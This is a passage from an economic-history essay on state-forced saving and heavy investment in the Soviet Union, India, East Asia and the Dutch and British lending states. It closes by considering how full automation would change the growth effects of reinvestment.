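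Scholars disagree about how much ordinary people gave up. In *Soviet Economic Growth*, a 1988 survey of Western research, Ofer found that household consumption per person fell slightly between 1928 and 1940, though schools and medical services expanded greatly. Allen, using newer output data, found that consumption per person rose by about a quarter by the late 1930s. Even in his account, wages fell in most urban jobs. Average consumption rose because millions of people moved from villages to cities, where people consumed more.

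The new industry mattered most after Germany invaded in June 1941. Within months the Soviet Union lost territory that had held about two-fifths of its population, and workers moved some 1,500 factories eastward by rail. The Soviet Union still built about 24,000 tanks in 1942, while Germany built about 6,000 with roughly three times as much steel. American and British aid helped, especially from 1943.

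The Soviet Union had been building up both its industry and its military before Germany invaded in 1941, and it still came close to defeat. It survived partly because it had enough land to retreat into while its factories switched to making weapons. A small state with the same industry would have lost that industry in the first summer of the invasion.

### The Soviet slowdown

By Ofer's figures, the Soviet economy was a quarter the size of the American economy in 1928, half in 1965, and about 60 per cent in 1977. Consumption fell from 73 per cent of output in 1928 to 55 per cent in 1980, at least ten percentage points lower than in most other countries. In constant prices, investment rose from 14 to 33 per cent of output between 1950 and 1980. Yet growth fell from 5.7 per cent a year in the 1950s to 2 per cent in the early 1980s.

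In 1970 the economist Martin Weitzman proposed that Soviet factories had added machines faster than workers, and that machines were a poor substitute for workers. He estimated an elasticity of substitution of about 0.4. Easterly and Fischer (1995), in *The Soviet Economic Decline*, reached a similar result with data up to 1987. They found that Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world for a country with that much investment and schooling.

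The growth rates in the next table come from their work, as reproduced in Popov (2006), *Life cycle of the centrally planned economy*. Productivity growth is the part of growth that extra capital does not explain, so it depends on the assumed elasticity. The last column is calculated from the others and shows how much 1 per cent more capital per worker added to output per worker, assuming an elasticity of 0.4.

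| Period | Output per worker, yearly growth | Capital per worker, yearly growth | Productivity growth, elasticity 1 | Productivity growth, elasticity 0.4 | Gain from 1% more capital, elasticity 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–59 | 5.8% | 7.4% | 2.8% | 1.1% | 0.64% |
| 1960–69 | 3.0% | 5.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 0.35% |
| 1970–79 | 2.1% | 5.0% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.18% |
| 1980–87 | 1.4% | 4.0% | −0.2% | 1.1% | 0.08% |

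If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor was 1, technical progress stopped. If it was 0.4, technical progress continued at a steady pace, but new machines came to add almost no output because there were no spare workers to operate them.

At the lower elasticity, 0.4, a fivefold rise in capital per worker cuts capital's income relative to wages by a factor of about 11. Ofer notes that Weitzman's estimates imply that capital's share of Soviet industrial income fell from 80 per cent in 1950 to 27 per cent in 1978, and finds so steep a fall hard to believe.

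The estimate is also fragile. Beare, in *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited* (2008), found an error in Easterly and Fischer's equations that made the level of technology jump at the end of each decade. Saul (2017), in *Low elasticity of substitution or extensive growth?*, reports that correcting it raises the elasticity from 0.37 to 0.75, with a much larger margin of error. Easterly and Fischer accepted the criticism in *Reply to Brendan Beare*, but still found a low elasticity with a modified model. If capital initially earns a third of income, an unlimited number of machines would raise output by 27 per cent at an elasticity of 0.37, but would more than triple it at 0.75.

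Other evidence of a labour shortage doesn't depend on these equations. Allen cites figures showing that the share of first-shift jobs left unfilled rose from 1 per cent in 1960 to 12 per cent in 1985. Popov reports that by the late 1980s about a quarter of industry's capital had no workers to run it. Soviet machine-building plants had 2.5 times as many machines as American ones, but only 63 workers for every 100 machines.

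In principle, Soviet planners could have closed old factories and moved their workers to new ones. Popov argues that they rarely did because replacing equipment interrupted production, and managers had to meet each year's target. Soviet industry retired 2 to 3 per cent of its capital a year, while American manufacturers retired 4 to 5 per cent. New plants competed for workers with old ones that should have closed.

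Allen blames the planners for nearly the opposite mistake, spending too much on modernising old factories and too little on building new ones. Official statistics show more spending on reconstruction in the 1980s, but Popov doubts them because so little old equipment was retired. Either way, planners kept obsolete plants open. Allen adds that as older oil fields and mines ran down, the planners spent heavily in Siberia to supply those plants. He thinks the low elasticity reflects these decisions and not the technology in Soviet factories, which could have run with fewer workers.

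The Soviet Union spent another 15 to 17 per cent of output on defence in the early 1980s, about three times the American share, because it was trying to match a rival with a much larger economy. Easterly and Fischer found that defence spending contributed only modestly to the slowdown. Allen emphasises the scientists and engineers whom the military took from civilian industry. He attributes half of the fall in growth per head to slower productivity growth, and treats that half as the most the arms race could have caused.

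The Soviet Union became the second military power in the world. Whether its economy succeeded depends on which countries it is compared with. Allen compares it with countries that were poor in 1928, of which only Japan clearly did better. Zhuravskaya, Guriev and Markevich (2024), in *New Russian Economic History*, compare it with rich countries and conclude that Russia underperformed them throughout its history. The comparison with rich countries is the relevant one for a state that wants to outgrow the leader. The Soviet Union gained on the United States by about 1.8 per cent a year for half a century and then stopped.

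### India's plan

The Indian statistician Prasanta Mahalanobis independently developed a model like Feldman's in 1953. The model guided India's second Five-Year Plan, from 1956 to 1961, which favoured steel and heavy machinery. Hagemann (2022) notes in *Feldman and the Strategy for Economic Growth* that the rise of development planning in countries such as India revived Feldman's ideas in the West.

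India's investment share rose from about 10 per cent of output in the early 1950s to over 20 per cent by the late 1970s. Economic growth stayed near 3.5 per cent a year, and population growth absorbed more than half of that.

Within two years of the plan's start, India ran short of foreign currency to pay for imported machinery. It could not yet make the machines that its new industries needed, so it lacked Feldman's closed loop. Import barriers and a system of government licences also protected inefficient firms from competition. Many factories ran below capacity, so building more did little for growth. A shortage of workers can't explain the weak growth, because India had even more underemployed villagers than Russia had in 1928.

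### Singapore and growth accounting

Singapore combined private firms with forced saving. By 1984 the government required employers and workers together to put half of each worker's wage, up to a limit, into a state-run savings fund. Foreign companies built many of the country's factories. *The Tyranny of Numbers* (Young, 1994) found that Singapore's investment rose from 11 per cent of output in 1960 to 47 per cent in 1984. Hong Kong's share stayed at about 20 per cent, according to Marginal Revolution's *What happened to Alywn Young’s Hong Kong vs. Singapore contrast?* (2012).

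Young estimated how much of East Asia's growth came from using more capital and labour and how much from using them better. He counted better-educated workers as more labour. The table gives yearly growth rates from 1966 to 1990 (1991 for Hong Kong). The figures for South Korea and Taiwan leave out farming.

| Economy | Output | Capital | Labour | Productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 7.3% | 8.0% | 3.2% | 2.3% |
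| Singapore | 8.5% | 11.5% | 5.7% | −0.3% |
| South Korea | 10.4% | 13.7% | 6.4% | 1.6% |
| Taiwan | 9.6% | 12.3% | 5.1% | 2.4% |

The method weights each input's growth by its share of income. In Singapore, capital received 53 per cent of income and labour 47 per cent. Capital grew by 11.5 per cent and contributed 0.53 × 11.5, or 6.1 points of growth. Labour grew by 5.7 per cent and contributed 0.47 × 5.7, or 2.7 points. Together they account for 8.8 points, slightly more than the 8.5 per cent by which output grew, so productivity fell.

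Much of this growth could happen only once. The share of Singapore's population with jobs rose from 27 to 51 per cent, and the share of workers with at least some secondary education rose from 16 to 66 per cent. Output per worker grew by 4.0 per cent a year, compared with 4.7 per cent in Hong Kong, although Singapore invested about twice as large a share of its output for much of the period.

In "The Myth of Asia's Miracle" (1994), the economist Paul Krugman used Young's results to compare Singapore with the Soviet Union. He argued that both had grown by mobilising resources and that Singapore's growth would therefore have to slow as well.

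Young records that the government of Singapore gave him its unpublished data while disagreeing with all his conclusions. The data were poor. Young found that at least 40 per cent of the official index of manufacturing output was not adjusted for price changes. Because electronics were getting cheaper, this could have hidden some real growth.

Chang-Tai Hsieh later used prices to study the question. By Young's figures, Singapore's capital grew 3 per cent a year faster than its output, so capital per unit of output doubled over 24 years. If capital's share of income stayed the same, the return on capital should have halved. Hsieh found no such fall in market returns, and estimated that productivity had grown by around 2 per cent a year. His measures have problems too, since the government influenced interest rates and gave investors tax breaks.

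Singapore's growth slowed, but the country didn't stagnate as the Soviet Union did. Its output per head, adjusted for prices, is now well above that of the United States. Krugman's comparison explained Singapore's earlier growth better than it predicted what followed, perhaps because Singapore's firms had to sell abroad and could not keep making goods that nobody wanted.

Low productivity growth, which Krugman considered a weakness, would not be one for a self-copying industry. Singapore's capital grew by 11.5 per cent a year but added only 6.1 percentage points to annual growth, because workers supplied about half of production. In an economy without workers, the same capital growth would have added the full 11.5 points and could have continued without any improvement in methods.

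### Where heavy investment worked

South Korea is the best example of a state that rose by investing heavily. By Young's figures, investment rose from about 5 per cent of output in the early 1950s to 20 per cent in the mid-1960s and almost 40 per cent by 1991. The economy outside farming grew 10.4 per cent a year between 1966 and 1990, becoming 12 times as large.

Easterly and Fischer's comparison suggests that heavy investment in itself did not ruin the Soviet economy. Capital per unit of output rose at least as fast in South Korea, Japan and Taiwan as in the Soviet Union. The difference was that each of those countries kept finding productive uses for its capital. South Korean firms bought foreign machinery, learned to make their own and then had to compete in export markets. The government also withdrew cheap credit from some firms that failed to export.

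South Korea's rise depended only partly on domestic saving. In the 1960s the country invested far more than it saved and covered the difference with foreign loans and American aid. A state competing with its lenders might not be able to get such loans or aid.

North Korea also put heavy industry first, and for some years after the Korean War it was probably richer than the South. The North spent a very large share of its output on arms and cut itself off from most foreign technology. South Korea's economy is now about 60 times as large as the North's. But North Korea has nuclear weapons, and the South's larger economy has not given it control over the North.

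Japan invested over a third of its output by the late 1960s and grew by 9 to 10 per cent a year from the mid-1950s to 1973. In 1995 its economy was more than 70 per cent as large as the American one at market exchange rates. It is now about a seventh as large, partly because the yen has weakened.

Japan still invested about a third of its output in 1990, as share and land prices began to collapse. Growth then fell to about 1 per cent a year. Banks kept lending to firms that couldn't repay them, which tied up workers and capital that better firms could have used. The working-age population also peaked in 1995 and has since shrunk by about 15 per cent. For much of the time since the late 1990s, output per working-age person has grown about as fast as in the United States, so the decline in the working-age population explains much of the later stagnation.

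Japanese savers, with fewer good investments at home, sent much of their money abroad. Japan was the world's largest net creditor for more than three decades and is the largest foreign holder of American government debt. These assets earn Japan income, but they have done little to stop its share of world output from falling.

China has taken high investment further than any other large economy. Popov notes that it grew by close to 10 per cent a year from 1978 to 2005 while investing a rising share of its output. That share peaked at about 47 per cent around 2011. At market exchange rates, China's economy was about an eighth the size of the American one in 2000 and three-quarters its size in 2021. China now has over a quarter of the world's manufacturing and builds more than half of the world's new ships by tonnage, so investment has raised its industrial and military rank.

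The returns on China's investment have fallen. In the mid-2000s China invested about 40 per cent of its output and grew by more than 11 per cent a year, so each extra unit of yearly output took about three and a half units of investment. In 2024 it again invested about 40 per cent but grew by 5 per cent, so each extra unit took about eight. An automated economy with an r of 0.8 would need one and a quarter units, not counting wear.

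Some of the fall comes from catching up, since China has already built the railways and power stations it most needed. Some comes from waste, above all in housing, where developers built millions of flats that people did not want to buy. Investment in fixed assets fell in 2025, according to official figures, and at market exchange rates China's economy has slipped to less than two-thirds the size of America's.

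Chinese firms are already replacing some of the missing workers with machines. They installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half of the world total. These robots still need people to build and maintain them, so they have eased the labour shortage but not ended it.

Growth also raised saving in all these countries, because people whose incomes rise quickly take time to get used to spending more. Comparing investment shares with growth rates therefore exaggerates how much of the growth came from thrift.

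### States that lent their savings

The Dutch Republic was the richest country in Europe in the seventeenth century, and its merchants and landowners kept saving after its trade stopped growing. Dutch governments could borrow at 3 per cent or less, so savers looked for better returns abroad. By the late eighteenth century they had lent foreigners more than a year of national income. They held a sizeable share of the British national debt, so Dutch savings had helped pay for the British navy.

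A century of saving had given the Dutch a large income, but they had no army that could protect it. Britain attacked the Republic in 1780 and ruined much of its shipping. France invaded in 1795 and demanded an indemnity of 100 million guilders. Several of the governments that had borrowed from Amsterdam suspended payments during the wars that followed. In 1810 Napoleon annexed the country and cut the interest on Dutch public debt by two-thirds.

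Britain later did the same on a larger scale. Between 1870 and 1914 its investors sent an average of about 5 per cent of national income abroad each year, and over 8 per cent just before the war. By 1914 they owned foreign assets worth about £4 billion, more than one and a half times the country's yearly output. About a fifth of these assets were in the United States, where British investors helped finance the railways while the American economy was overtaking Britain's.

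If Britain had invested the money at home, it would have narrowed the gap with the United States but still lost its rank. In Solow's model with a capital share of one third, raising home investment from about 8 to about 13 per cent of output would eventually have made British output about a quarter larger. But the American economy grew about 2 per cent a year faster than the British one from 1870 to 1913, so the ratio of American to British output rose 2.4-fold. The United States had far more land, and its population was growing much faster.

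The two world wars used up much of what Britain had accumulated. In the first, the government sold a large part of the country's American securities to pay for supplies. It also lent heavily to allies, including Russia, whose new government repudiated its debts in 1918. In the second, Britain sold about £1.1 billion of overseas investments and took on about £3 billion of new foreign debt. In 1941, under American pressure, it sold the American Viscose Corporation, a large and profitable textile company, for much less than it was worth.

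The assets did pay for American weapons and food in 1940, when Britain could not have produced enough itself and the United States would not yet lend. Foreign property can therefore serve as a reserve for war, but only if the country it is in stays friendly and can deliver the goods. Britain's investments in Germany were no help. Since the owner must sell in a hurry, the buyer can demand a low price.

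### What automation would change

Full automation would remove the shortage of labour that limited the Soviet Union after about 1970 and Japan after 1995, and that now affects China. That shortage was the main reason saving more stopped producing growth. The failure of Soviet investment in the 1970s is therefore poor evidence against the claim that reinvestment would produce growth in an automated economy. Soviet growth in the 1930s, when spare workers were plentiful, is more relevant and somewhat supports the claim.

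Ageing equipment would also matter less. In Popov's account, Soviet growth declined once the factories built under the first five-year plans wore out. In an industry that grows by 0.8 a year, old machines are such a small share of the total that failing to replace them would have little effect, at least until growth slowed.

Poor allocation would remain, and it directly lowers the growth rate. If a share w of investment goes into things that are never useful, growth is s × (1 − w) × r. A state that saves 80 per cent of its output and wastes 40 per cent of those savings grows more slowly than one that saves 50 per cent and wastes nothing. India's steelworks and China's empty flats suggest that waste on this scale is possible, and governments that can force saving can often also ignore signs that they are investing badly. Better software might help planners match supplies with needs. But Allen's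 criticism of Soviet planners is that people carried out plans with the wrong aims, and software controlled by the same leaders could carry out such plans even faster.

Preparing for war would slow growth more if industry could copy itself. Ofer cites a forecasting model from the 1980s in which freezing Soviet defence spending would have raised growth by only 0.12 percentage points a year, though he thought the figure might be too low. In an AK economy with an r of 0.8, moving 10 per cent of output from arms to factories raises growth by 8 points. A rival that could force such a state into an arms race would slow its growth much more than the United States slowed the Soviet Union's.

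Automation would only partly remedy technological backwardness. The Soviet military took scarce engineers away from civilian industry, and machines that could do research would ease that shortage. But they would not make managers willing to interrupt production to install new inventions.

The Dutch and the British invested abroad partly because returns at home were low. In an AK economy, those returns would not fall as capital accumulated, so this motive for lending to rivals would weaken. Anyone who lent or built abroad for other reasons would still risk having their assets seized.

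The historical cases are better evidence about whether governments can keep consumption low than about how much faster a thrifty state would grow if it no longer needed workers, since none of these states reached that point. The Soviet state held consumption well below the usual level for half a century without losing power, so the political part of the argument for thrift is not far-fetched. But the United States remained the larger economy throughout, though it invested a smaller share of its output for most of that time. It began with a fourfold lead, and the Soviet Union didn't grow at its best rate for long enough to catch up.
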